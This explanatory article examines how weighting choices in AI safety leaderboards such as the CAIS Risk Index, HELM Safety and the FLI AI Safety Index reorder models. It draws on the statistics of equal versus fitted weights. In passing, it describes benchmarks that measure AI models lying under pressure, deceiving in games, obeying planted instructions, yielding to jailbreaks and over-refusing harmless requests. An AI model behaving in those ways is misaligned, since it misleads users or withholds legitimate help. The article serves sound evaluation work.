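# When weighting choices in AI safety leaderboards change model rankings

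## What a composite safety score is and who sets its weights

An AI safety leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, or the companies that build them, by their results on tests of harmful, dishonest or reckless behaviour. Most leaderboards combine the results of several tests into one number per model, so someone has to decide how much each test counts. That decision can determine which model ranks higher when, for example, one resists attackers well but is overconfident and another rarely lies but helps with dangerous laboratory work. People who study prediction have long found that weights often matter surprisingly little, but this finding applies only partly to safety rankings, which use weights for a different purpose.

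### The arithmetic, on three invented models

Each test or category whose score enters the final number is a component, and the number itself is a composite score. The usual recipe is a weighted mean. Every component has a stated weight, which is a share such as one half or one quarter, and the shares sum to one. To get the composite, multiply each component score by its weight and add up the products:

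composite = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

With equal weights, a composite safety score is the ordinary average of the test scores. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training. The example below uses three made-up models, each scored out of 100 on three made-up tests.

| | Resisting jailbreaks | Honesty under pressure | Answering harmless requests | Composite, equal weights | Composite, jailbreaks count half |
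|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| Model B | 70 | 75 | 90 | 78.3 | 76.3 |
| Model C | 50 | 70 | 75 | 65.0 | 61.3 |

Model B leads by 1.7 points when the three tests have equal weight. If jailbreaks count for half the score and the other two tests for a quarter each, Model A leads by almost four points, even though neither model's behavior has changed.

A few statistical terms help to describe what is going on. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean: take each score's distance from the mean, square it, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of scores, and take the square root. It comes to 20 points for the jailbreak test, 15 for harmless requests and only 5 for honesty. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It runs from 1, when the points fall on a rising straight line, through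 0, when there is no linear pattern, to -1, when they fall on a descending line. The jailbreak and honesty scores above have a correlation of 1, since A, B and C come in the same order and at even steps on both. Between jailbreaks and harmless requests it is -0.5. (Nobody should take a correlation across three models seriously, but the arithmetic is the same for eighty.)

Real tests rarely share a unit. One yields a refusal rate, another an error in stated confidence, and a third a letter grade. Normalisation puts the scores on a common scale before they are combined. A common method is to subtract the test's mean from each score and divide by the standard deviation. In the toy table, Model A's scores become 1, 1 and -1, and Model B's become 0, 0 and 1. Their averages are now identical, so Model B has lost its lead even though the stated weights are still one third each.

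The last tool, Kendall's tau, measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that stand in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that stand in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give -1. The two composites in the table differ only by a swap at the top, so they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, and tau is (2 - 1)/3, or 0.33. In a table of ten models, which has 45 pairs, the same swap would give a tau of 0.96. Tau should therefore be read alongside the number of models in the table. It is also the same whether the swap is between first and second place or between ninth and tenth.

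### Six tests at one sixth each

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, runs a leaderboard called the Risk Index. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explained at the launch in late 2025, the index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer:

- Agent Red Teaming: how often attackers get an AI agent to misbehave, for instance by leaking confidential data or by obeying instructions planted in its input.
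- The refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test: how far a model will answer expert-level virology questions that specialists have marked as too hazardous to answer.
- Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration: how far a model's stated confidence departs from its actual accuracy on 2,500 very hard academic questions.
- MASK: how easily pressure gets a model to state something that contradicts its own expressed beliefs.
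- Machiavelli: how much a model deceives in 30 text-based games.
- TextQuests Harm: how often a model takes wantonly harmful actions in text adventure games.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reproduces the standings from 15 May 2026 for one flagship model per company. Meta's model had no results.

| Model | Agent Red Teaming | Virology | Miscalibration | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests | Average |
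|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | none | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 57.7 |
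| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 69.3 |

The full leaderboard lists more than one model per developer. When GPT-5.5 came out, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #72* placed it fourth, behind three Anthropic models. Several developers on the leaderboard have released newer models since.

Each test has a stated weight of one sixth, so a ten-point improvement in calibration on exam questions raises the average by 1.7 points, the same as a ten-point improvement in resistance to attacks on agents. The launch announcement gives no argument for equal weights. One possible defence is that overconfident answers mislead people every day, while a successful attack needs an attacker. But a hospital choosing a model to summarise research and a bank choosing an agent with access to customer accounts would probably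 disagree about how much each improvement matters. The Future of Life Institute says it included these tests because their results correlate only weakly with general capability, which makes it harder to pass off a smarter model as a safer one. That is a reason to include all six tests, but it doesn't help decide how much each should count.

The top two rows show how much one test can affect the overall score. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 7.5 points overall, and the virology test alone accounts for 7.0 of them. Without that test, the averages would be 33.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 33.9 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 has the better (lower) score on three of the six tests, including Agent Red Teaming.

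### Why an equal average is still a choice

Under equal weighting, each topic's share of the score depends on how the organisers divide the subject into tests, so the method is less neutral than it looks. Suppose an index has six tests and the organisers split one of them into two halves, each listed as a separate test. All tests are still weighted equally, but if the halves give much the same results, the original test now counts twice as much as each of the others. Its share of the total rises from one sixth (17 percent) to two sevenths (29 percent).

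This can change rankings in the real table. Suppose CAIS had split its virology questions into two tests, such as one on growing viruses and one on modifying them, and each model had scored the same on both. GPT-5.5's average would rise from 42.3 to 48.2, and Grok 4.3's would fall from 47.1 to 46.6. Grok would take second place, even though it scored 90.1 for vulnerability to attacks on agents and GPT-5.5 scored 41.5.

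Nobody would list the same test twice in good faith, but a leaderboard can include tests that nearly duplicate each other. Two of the six CAIS tests take place in text-based games, so behaviour in such games holds a third of the weight. Merging the two tests into one component, and giving each of the five resulting components a fifth of the weight, leaves all eight models in the same order. So how the tests are grouped only sometimes affects the ranking, and readers cannot tell when it does from the list of tests alone.

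*HELM Safety*, a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, combines five existing tests to cover six kinds of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues took these categories from AI developers' acceptable-use policies and first ran the tests on 24 models. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to detect social bias. SimpleSafetyTests contains 100 clearly harmful prompts, HarmBench measures resistance to jailbreaks, and AnthropicRedTeam draws on attacks that people devised against earlier models. XSTest mixes safe and unsafe prompts, so a model also loses points for refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a safer model.

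Three of those five tests consist entirely of attempts to get harmful output, so they hold 60 percent of the weight in an equal average. Social bias, which only BBQ covers, gets 20 percent. Kaiyom and colleagues chose the tests to maximise coverage of risks, which is a sensible aim, but in a plain average the number of tests for each risk also sets its weight. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a page in a Stanford catalogue of evaluation data, lists results for 81 models on one of the three harmful-output tests and marks it as saturated, which means that models now score so close to the top that the test does little to tell them apart.

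Leaving a test out gives it a weight of zero, and the choice of which tests to leave out may be the largest weighting decision. HELM Safety and the Risk Index both give their tests equal weight, but they rank models differently. Qwen3.6 Max came first of eight models, with a score of 0.98, in the HELM Safety results that the Future of Life Institute retrieved at the end of May 2026, but it came fifth on the Risk Index. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is about 0.54 if the one tie counts as neither agreement nor disagreement.

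A missing result also changes the weights, but only for the model that lacks it. Qwen has no Agent Red Teaming score, so its Risk Index average covers five tests at one fifth each. If it had scored 90 on the missing test, close to Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral, its average would have been 61.9 and it would have dropped from fifth to seventh. In the HELM Safety table, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of 0.00 on BBQ and an average of 0.87, which is the mean of its other four scores. Including the zero would lower its average to 0.70 and move it from a tie for fourth place to seventh. A zero on a multiple-choice test looks more like a technical fault than a finding about bias, so dropping it may well be right, but Gemini's 0.87 and Grok's 0.87 are then averages of different sets of tests.

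### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, publishes an index that ranks companies. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4), and Information Sharing (10). Indicators include benchmark results, whistleblowing policies, and records of lobbying on safety laws.

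Staff at the institute gathered the evidence and passed it to seven outside experts, who gave each company a letter grade in each domain they covered. The grades convert to numbers on the scale that American universities use, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. Within a domain, the experts use no formula and apply what the institute calls "discretionary weights", so one may treat a missing safety framework as decisive while another may weigh the indicators equally. The domain score is the mean of the experts' grades. The overall score is the plain mean of the six domain scores, so each domain has a stated weight of one sixth.

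This design handles duplicates better than a flat list would. The latest edition added two indicators to Current Harms, on safety incidents and on military use. In a flat average over all indicators, that addition alone would have raised the domain's share from 7 in 35 to 9 in 37, or from 20 to 24 percent. With a fixed sixth per domain, the share doesn't change. The drawback is that an indicator's weight now depends on how the domains are divided. If the experts weighed indicators evenly within each domain, each of the four in Existential Safety would carry about 4.2 percent of the overall score and each of the ten in Information Sharing 1.7 percent. Governance could reasonably be merged into Information Sharing, which would raise every remaining domain's share to a fifth.

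Outsiders cannot work out what weights the experts used, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Not every expert grades every domain, so one of three graders in a domain has twice as much influence there as one of six would. The institute concedes an "inherent tension" between leaving the weights to expert judgement and keeping the grading consistent. I think accepting some inconsistency is reasonable for evidence this mixed, because a fixed formula would have to set the relative weights of a bug bounty and a human trial of weapons-related assistance. But it means readers can recalculate only the top level of the index.

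A company's high rank is weak evidence about the safety of any particular model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark suites that test model behaviour, including HELM Safety and the CAIS tests. All four are in the Current Harms domain, and if the indicators in that domain were weighted equally, the four would make up about 7 percent of a company's overall score. Alibaba Cloud's Qwen came first on HELM Safety in May, but the company got a D-. Grok 4.3 was third of eight on the Risk Index, while its maker xAI was seventh of nine companies with an F. Meta placed fourth among the companies even though its flagship model had no results on any of the four suites. These results are compatible because the model rankings help a buyer who wants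 to know how a chatbot responds to an attack, while the company grades help a regulator who wants to know whether a firm would report a serious incident.

The publisher sets the top-level weights in all of these cases, and other publishers have set them differently. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December 2026, covers five evaluations and uses a "refusal-weighted mean" designed to give more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports its 17 benchmarks separately, leaving readers to weight them.

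## Why equal weights often predict as well as the best weights

Psychologists debated how to weight scores long before anyone ranked AI models. They wanted to predict outcomes, such as which university applicants would do well, by combining a few scores for each person. By the late 1970s, researchers had found that a plain sum of the scores often predicts about as well as a sum with carefully fitted weights, and sometimes better. Defenders of equal-weighted leaderboards can cite this work, so it matters what the researchers measured and assumed.

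### Judges, random weights and equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gathered the evidence in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A proper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are chosen to predict an outcome, called the criterion, as well as possible. The usual method is regression, which finds the weights that bring the sum closest to the known outcomes of past cases. An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are chosen some other way, such as by making them equal, following intuition, or generating them at random.

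One of his examples comes from his own department at the University of Oregon. In 1969 the faculty rated 111 graduate students on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The predictors were each student's Graduate Record Examination score, undergraduate grade average and the selectivity of their undergraduate college. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, though this comparison covered only 23 students because the committee kept changing its scale. Regression weights, fitted on half the students and tested on new ones, gave a correlation of 0.38. Equal weights on the standardised predictors gave 0.48.

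Dawes and a colleague, B. Corrigan, had assembled five such comparisons in 1974. Each number below is a correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| Criterion | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
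| The same grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings, 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | none | 0.97 |

A model of a judge is a regression fitted to that judge's own verdicts and then used in the judge's place. For the random column, the two researchers fixed only the sign of each weight, so that a good score always counted in a candidate's favour, and chose its size at random. They drew ten thousand sets of weights for each data set. On average these did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights beat both in every data set. Equal weights beat random ones because they are the average of many random weightings. An average of imperfect predictions correlates better with the outcome than the predictions do on average, because some of their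 errors cancel.

The ellipse experiment is the oddest of the five because its true rule had no fixed weights. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three features still correlated 0.97 with these values.

In the psychiatric data, however, equal weights predicted much less well than the best weights. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the criterion's variance that a prediction accounts for, which here is 21 percent for regression and 12 percent for equal weights. Equal weighting therefore lost almost half of the variance in diagnosis that the eleven test scores could predict. It still beat the average clinician, the comparison Dawes cared about most.

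He argues that simple sums beat experts because people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at adding it up. In a 1972 study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of each biopsy and also rated its overall severity. The overall rating had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival. This suggests that people who build composite scores should spend more effort choosing the components than weighting them.

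### Wainer's theorem, with the missing factor restored

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to prove that the pattern was no accident. The paper's subtitle is "It Don't Make No Nevermind". The theorem assumes that:

- every predictor, and the criterion too, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1;
- the predictors do not correlate with one another;
- the analyst knows which direction of each predictor is good, so all weights are positive;
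- the true best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and the analyst uses 0.5 for all of them.

Start with a single predictor, x. Let β be its best weight and a the weight that somebody uses instead. The two predictions differ by (β - a)x, and since x has a variance of 1, the variance of that difference is (β - a)². This is the extra share of the criterion's variance that the wrong weight leaves unexplained:

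loss = (β - a)²

If the best weight is 0.9, the prediction explains 81 percent of the variance. Using 0.8 or 1.0 instead costs one percentage point.

With k uncorrelated predictors the losses simply add up, so the remaining task is to find the average of (β - 0.5)² when β can fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. An average of this kind is an integral of the squared error multiplied by the probability density. The interval is half a unit wide and the total probability must be 1, so the density is 2:

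expected loss per predictor = ∫ (β - 0.5)² × 2 dβ, from 0.25 to 0.75, = 2 × 1/96 = 1/48

Wainer's printed integral omits the density, so it gives 1/96 instead of 1/48. The correct figure can be checked in two ways. A uniform distribution of width w has variance w²/12, which is 1/48 when w is 0.5. The largest possible error is 0.25, which gives a loss of 1/16, and the average squared error over such an interval is always a third of the largest, which is again 1/48. The same mistake appears in a warm-up example in the paper, where the weight used varies uniformly from 0.8 to 1.0 around a best value of 0.9. The printed expected loss is 0.00067, but the correct value is 0.0033, a third of the maximum loss of 0.01.

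The theorem's limit on the expected loss should therefore be k/48, not k/96. For three predictors, that is 6.3 percent of the criterion's variance instead of 3.1 percent. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, credits J. E. Laughlin with a correction published in 1978. That year, McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, still used the old limit, giving a maximum loss for two predictors of 2.1 percent (2/96) instead of 4.2 percent (2/48).

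A loss twice as large is still modest. Rozeboom's more damaging objection was that the premises can hold for at most three predictors. When predictors are uncorrelated, each one explains a share β² of the criterion's variance, and the shares cannot total more than 1. Weights spread around 0.5 have an average square above 0.25, so four of them would explain more than 100% of the variance. This alone puts the Risk Index, which has six tests, outside the theorem.

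Suppose the best weights for six uncorrelated predictors are 0.20, 0.26, 0.32, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.50, so that the heaviest predictor counts two and a half times as much as the lightest. The squares of these weights sum to 0.798, so the best composite explains 79.8 percent of the variance. An equally weighted composite explains 73.5 percent, a loss of 6.3 percentage points, which is smaller than most people would have guessed.

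Rozeboom also disliked the theorem's measure of loss because it depends on the scale of the composite as well as on the relative weights. With a single predictor, the average loss from using a weight of 0.5 is 1/48 by Wainer's measure, even though every positive weight puts the cases in the same order. Squared correlation with the criterion ignores scale, and the expected loss measured that way is (k - 1)/48 for k predictors, which is zero for one predictor and 4.2 percent for three. This measure is better for rankings because they depend only on order.

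If the true weights vary independently, correlations among the predictors don't change the expected loss, because the terms that involve two predictors average out to zero and the total stays at k/48. Wainer's 1976 paper says that the loss shrinks considerably when the predictors correlate, which isn't true in this case. Positive correlations do raise the variance that the composite explains, so the same loss becomes a smaller part of it.

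Rozeboom still accepts a milder thesis. If the predictors are fairly numerous and partly measure the same thing, rounding sensible weights to small whole numbers hardly changes the composite. He writes that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort". Giving one test 17 percent and another 18 percent, rather than weighting them equally, probably makes no practical difference to a leaderboard, but giving a test 40 percent rather than 10 could.

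### The flat maximum

The decision researchers Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards named this pattern the flat maximum. A graph of predictive accuracy against the weight on one predictor peaks at the best weight and is almost level near the peak, because the loss in accuracy grows with the square of the error in the weight, as the formula above shows. When the best weight is 0.9, an error of 0.1 lowers accuracy by one percentage point, an error of 0.2 by four, and an error of 0.4 by sixteen.

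Very different weightings can predict about equally well. Dawes gives the example of two uncorrelated predictors, X and Y. The composites X + 2Y and 2X + Y reverse the predictors' relative importance but still correlate at 0.80. Even random weights tend to predict tolerably well if each has the right sign.

*Fungible weights in multiple regression* (Waller, 2008) shows that with three or more predictors, any set of weights other than the best one belongs to an infinite family of sets that all predict equally well. With three uncorrelated predictors, each set of weights can be pictured as an arrow. Accuracy depends only on the angle between that arrow and the best one, so all the arrows at a given angle are equally accurate, and together they form a cone around the best arrow.

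Two composite scores can each correlate 0.95 with the best composite but only 0.81 with each other, because they can differ from the best one in opposite directions. Two leaderboard organisers could therefore both choose nearly optimal weights and publish noticeably different rankings, with no reason based on accuracy to prefer either.

### Why fitted weights do worse on new cases

A flat maximum explains why equal weights lose little accuracy, but not how they can predict better than regression weights, as they did with the Illinois and Oregon students. Wainer gives two reasons why regression is less accurate on new data. It fits the accidents of a limited sample along with the real pattern, and a few extreme cases can change the weights a lot. Equal weights avoid both problems because they are not estimated from the data.

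*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) gives a formula for the size of the first effect. With k predictors and n cases, regression should appear to explain k/(n - 1) of the variance by chance alone. The Illinois data had 10 predictors and 90 students, so ten random predictors would appear to explain about 11 percent of the variance in grades. In that data, the correlation with grades was 0.69 for the best weights in hindsight, 0.57 for regression on new cases, and 0.60 for equal weights. With 861 patients and 11 scores, chance contributes only 1.3 percent, and regression had no measurable loss of accuracy on new patients.

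Relying on several simulation studies, Dawes says that equal weights should predict new cases better than regression weights when there are fewer than 15 or 20 cases per predictor. He adds that the exact number depends on how predictable the criterion is and on how the predictors correlate. His own data support this, since the Oregon regression was fitted on half the students, about 18 per predictor, and equal weights still predicted clearly better.

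Researchers disagreed about whether to use equal weights with large samples. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, whose 1975 analysis did much to make equal weights respectable, did not recommend them when a sample was large enough to show that the true weights differ. Wainer thought unequal weights were rarely worth the trouble even then. The psychiatric data favour Einhorn and Hogarth, since with 78 patients per score the fitted weights were stable and predicted much better than equal weights.

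The same problem arises in investing. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recalls that Harry Markowitz, who shared a Nobel memorial prize after showing how to calculate the ideal mix of investments, split his own pension contributions equally between stocks and bonds. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal later estimated that, for a portfolio of 50 assets, the calculated mix would need about five centuries of data to beat equal shares reliably.

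Cook points out in *Robustness of equal weights* that regression is optimal, in a sense, if the relationship really is linear and the analyst has the right variables, so when a crude rule like equal weighting does as well, there may be another reason for its success. One of his readers suggested that equal weighting may work as an extreme form of shrinkage. Statisticians often use shrinkage to pull noisy estimates part of the way towards a common value. Equal weighting pulls them all the way, which helps when the estimates are mostly noise.

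Fitting weights for a safety leaderboard with six tests, at 15 to 20 cases per test, would require 90 to 120 models with known outcomes. With only the eight flagship models in the Risk Index standings above, six columns of random numbers would appear to explain, on average, 86 percent of the variation in any outcome. Even a table of a hundred models holds less information than its size suggests, because models from the same developer often share data and training methods. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default for predicting an outcome from a handful of test scores.

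### When there is no outcome to predict

That condition is the weak point of the comparison. In every study so far, somebody could eventually check the predictions. Dawes and colleagues describe a typical case, in which researchers followed prisoners released on parole in Pennsylvania. After a year, the parole board counted about a quarter of them as failures, for example because they had committed a new crime or absconded. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated more than 0.06 with any outcome. A formula using three background facts did better, but its correlation was still only 0.22.

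None of the leaderboards in the previous section checks its weights in this way. One possible criterion is the number of serious incidents per million uses in the year after release. Someone would have to record incidents in the same way for every model and adjust for some models doing riskier work than others. Until then, no measured correlation supports a claim that a composite "predicts safety well".

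Dawes considered what to do without a criterion. He supposed that an admissions committee would really like to predict something like "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define precisely and which would take at least twenty years to show. The committee still knows that intelligence and past accomplishment probably help, so it can standardise scores for both and add them up. Wainer also thought that the method works without a measurable criterion.

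Their advice is reasonable when everybody is trying to estimate the same fact, such as how many people a model will harm next year, even if no one can observe it yet. The flat maximum may well hold for that fact, although nobody could confirm this. But much of the disagreement over safety weights is about priorities. One person thinks a model that lies under pressure is worse than one that answers dangerous virology questions, and another thinks the reverse. No future observation would reveal the correct weight, because these two people are not estimating the same quantity. Changing the weights changes what the composite measures, so the evidence that equal weights are nearly as accurate as the best ones is irrelevant to their dispute.

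The best-known practical success of equal weighting came from a dispute about priorities. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard round-nosed bullet with a hollow-point one, which they said was more likely to stop a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that it caused worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, which produced three aims: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Separately, they had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each aim.

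The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. According to Dawes, equal weighting favored a bullet that was less likely to injure than either the standard bullet or the police chief's choice, and that stopped attackers better than the standard one. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

He presents this as a triumph of simple addition, but a footnote to the story gives much of the credit to something else. Only eight bullets escaped dominance, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and safety and better on one of them. Any sensible set of weights would have picked one of those eight. McClelland went further with the same data, treating stopping power and avoidance of injury as the two aims and scaling each from 0 to 1. Of 80 bullets, only three could win under any weighted sum:

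| Weight on stopping power | Winning bullet's stopping power | Winning bullet's avoidance of injury |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Above 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

Equal weights select the compromise bullet, but raising the weight on stopping power from 0.50 to 0.55 selects the most injurious of the three. If a policymaker sincerely weighted stopping power at 0.7, equal weights would select a bullet that scores 0.45 by that standard when one scoring 0.70 was available. The choice also depends on how many aims are counted. The experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders almost coincided, so those two aims act almost as a single aim. Giving each of the three original aims a third of the weight therefore leaves stopping power with about 0.33, right at the other weight where the selected bullet changes.

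### Close competitors can still change places

Even with a criterion, accuracy across a whole list is weak evidence of accuracy at the top. McClelland distinguishes regression, which aims to predict well for every case, from decision-making, which usually means picking the best one. The earlier literature had treated these as the same task. Dawes had answered a related complaint, that correlation was the wrong measure, by arguing that most social choices are comparative and that correlation reflects ranks well. He was right about the list as a whole, but most pairs in a list are too far apart for a moderate change of weights to reverse, and these pairs keep the correlation high even when neighbours change places.

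*Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) gives an example with four uncorrelated attributes whose true weights are 0.40, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18. The equally weighted composite correlates 0.944 with the true one. Even with a correlation this high, if the composites follow a normal distribution, the two weightings rank about 11 percent of all pairs in opposite order, or about five of the 45 pairs in a table of ten models.

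Two models can easily be ranked differently by the true weights and equal weights. For example, one model could score one standard deviation above average on the first attribute and average on the other three, while another scores average on the first and half a standard deviation above average on the others. The first model leads by 0.40 to 0.30 with the true weights, but the second leads by 0.375 to 0.25 with equal weights.

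The same thing happened in the Risk Index. Splitting the virology test in two moved Grok 4.3 above GPT-5.5, but the new average still correlates 0.98 with the original across the eight models, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.93.

How much a swap matters depends on what people do with the ranking. A department that admits twenty students loses little if the twentieth and twenty-first trade places, since they are probably about equally good. Someone who buys a single product can lose more. McClelland reports a comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes, which the Automobile Club of Southern California had weighted. Under the club's weights, the best car scored 68 points, while the car ranked first under equal weights scored 59.

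## How correlations between tests limit what weights can change

How many models change places when the weights change depends largely on how similar their order is across tests. If the order is the same on every test, no set of positive weights can alter the ranking. A modest change in weights can reorder much of the table when models that do well on one test tend to do badly on another.

### The agreement between two weightings

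Suppose one organisation gives the tests weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and another gives them weights v₁, v₂ and so on. Every model then has two composite scores. To find how strongly these correlate, one needs the variance of each composite and the covariance between them. The covariance of two sets of scores is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Write sᵢⱼ for the covariance between test i and test j, and S for the whole table of covariances. Each composite is a sum, so the covariance between the composites is a sum too, with one term for every pairing of a test in one composite with a test in the other:

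covariance = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ vⱼ sᵢⱼ

Statisticians shorten this to w'Sv. A composite's variance is its covariance with itself, w'Sw or v'Sv, so the correlation is:

r = w'Sv / √(w'Sw × v'Sv)

This holds for any set of tests, but it has too many ingredients to show a pattern. Six tests alone have 15 separate correlations. A simpler case has k tests, all standardised to a variance of 1 and all correlating with one another at the same value, ρ (rho). A test paired with itself then contributes wᵢvᵢ to the sum, and a test paired with a different one contributes ρwᵢvⱼ. Both sets of weights sum to one, so the products of the weights sum to one as well, and the covariance simplifies to:

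w'Sv = ρ + (1 - ρ) Σ wᵢvᵢ

Now let the v weights be equal, at 1/k each. Σ wᵢvᵢ is then 1/k whatever the other weights are, and the covariance becomes A = ρ + (1 - ρ)/k, which is also the variance of the equally weighted composite. The variance of the other composite depends on how uneven its weights are. The coefficient of variation, c, measures this by dividing the standard deviation of the weights by their mean. (Here the standard deviation divides by the number of weights, not one less, because the weights are a complete set and not a sample.) The squared weights sum to (1 + c²)/k, so the uneven composite has a variance of A + (1 - ρ)c²/k, and:

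r = √( A / (A + (1 - ρ)c²/k) )

A is the spread that equal weighting produces, and the other term is the spread that uneven weights add. Reweighting matters when the added spread is large compared with A. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, took an equivalent formula from a 1964 textbook by the psychologist Edwin Ghiselli. The formula also explains the correlation of 0.944 in John and Edwards' example, where the attributes are uncorrelated and c² is 0.123, so r is 1/√1.123.

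### Five tests with one counting for 40 percent

Suppose a leaderboard has five tests, one with a weight of 0.40 and four with 0.15 each. The mean weight is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so c is 0.5. If the tests are uncorrelated, A is 0.20 and the uneven weights add 0.05, so r is √(0.20/0.25), or 0.894.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation r between two composites can be converted into an expected number of swaps. The composites can be drawn as two arrows separated by an angle whose cosine is r. The difference between two randomly chosen models is a third arrow that is equally likely to point in any direction. The composites rank the two models in opposite order only if that arrow falls into one of two wedges, each as wide as the angle between the composites. The expected share of pairs in opposite order is therefore arccos(r)/π, with the angle in radians.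 Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the expected number of swaps is 190 × arccos(r)/π.

| Correlation between tests | Variance with equal weights (A) | Variance added by uneven weights | Correlation between composites | Pairs in opposite order | Pairs out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.986 | 5% | 10 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.894 | 15% | 28 |
| -0.2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.632 | 28% | 54 |

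Every row uses the same weights, but they reorder five times as many pairs of models when the correlation between tests is -0.2 as when it is 0.6. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.22 between agent-safety benchmarks. At that correlation, r would be 0.95 and about 19 pairs would change order.

The correlation cannot fall much below the value in the last row. The sum of k standardised scores has a variance of k + k(k - 1)ρ, and a variance is never negative, so ρ cannot be lower than -1/(k - 1). For five tests, this minimum is -0.25. Near the minimum, every model has almost the same plain average, because its strengths on some tests are offset by weaknesses on others. At -0.24, r falls to 0.34 and the two weightings order about 39 percent of model pairs differently.

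Comparing uneven weights only with equal weights can understate how much rankings change, because equal weights lie between all the uneven weightings. If two organisations each give 0.40 to one test and 0.15 to each of the others, but favour different tests, their composites correlate at 0.964 when ρ is 0.6, at 0.75 when it is 0, and at only 0.25 when it is -0.2. With 20 models, the two composites would rank about 16, 44 and 80 pairs in opposite order, respectively. Two published leaderboards that use the same five tests may therefore disagree this much only because they weight the tests differently.

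### What Wilks proved about large sets of tests

S. S. Wilks's *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938) deals with composites that have no outcome to predict, so it fits safety leaderboards more closely than Wainer's theorem about regression weights does. According to Newman's summary of the result, the average correlation between two weighted sums of the same k variables falls short of 1 by an amount on the order of 1/k. The gap shrinks as the number of tests grows, and it shrinks faster when the positive correlations between them are stronger.

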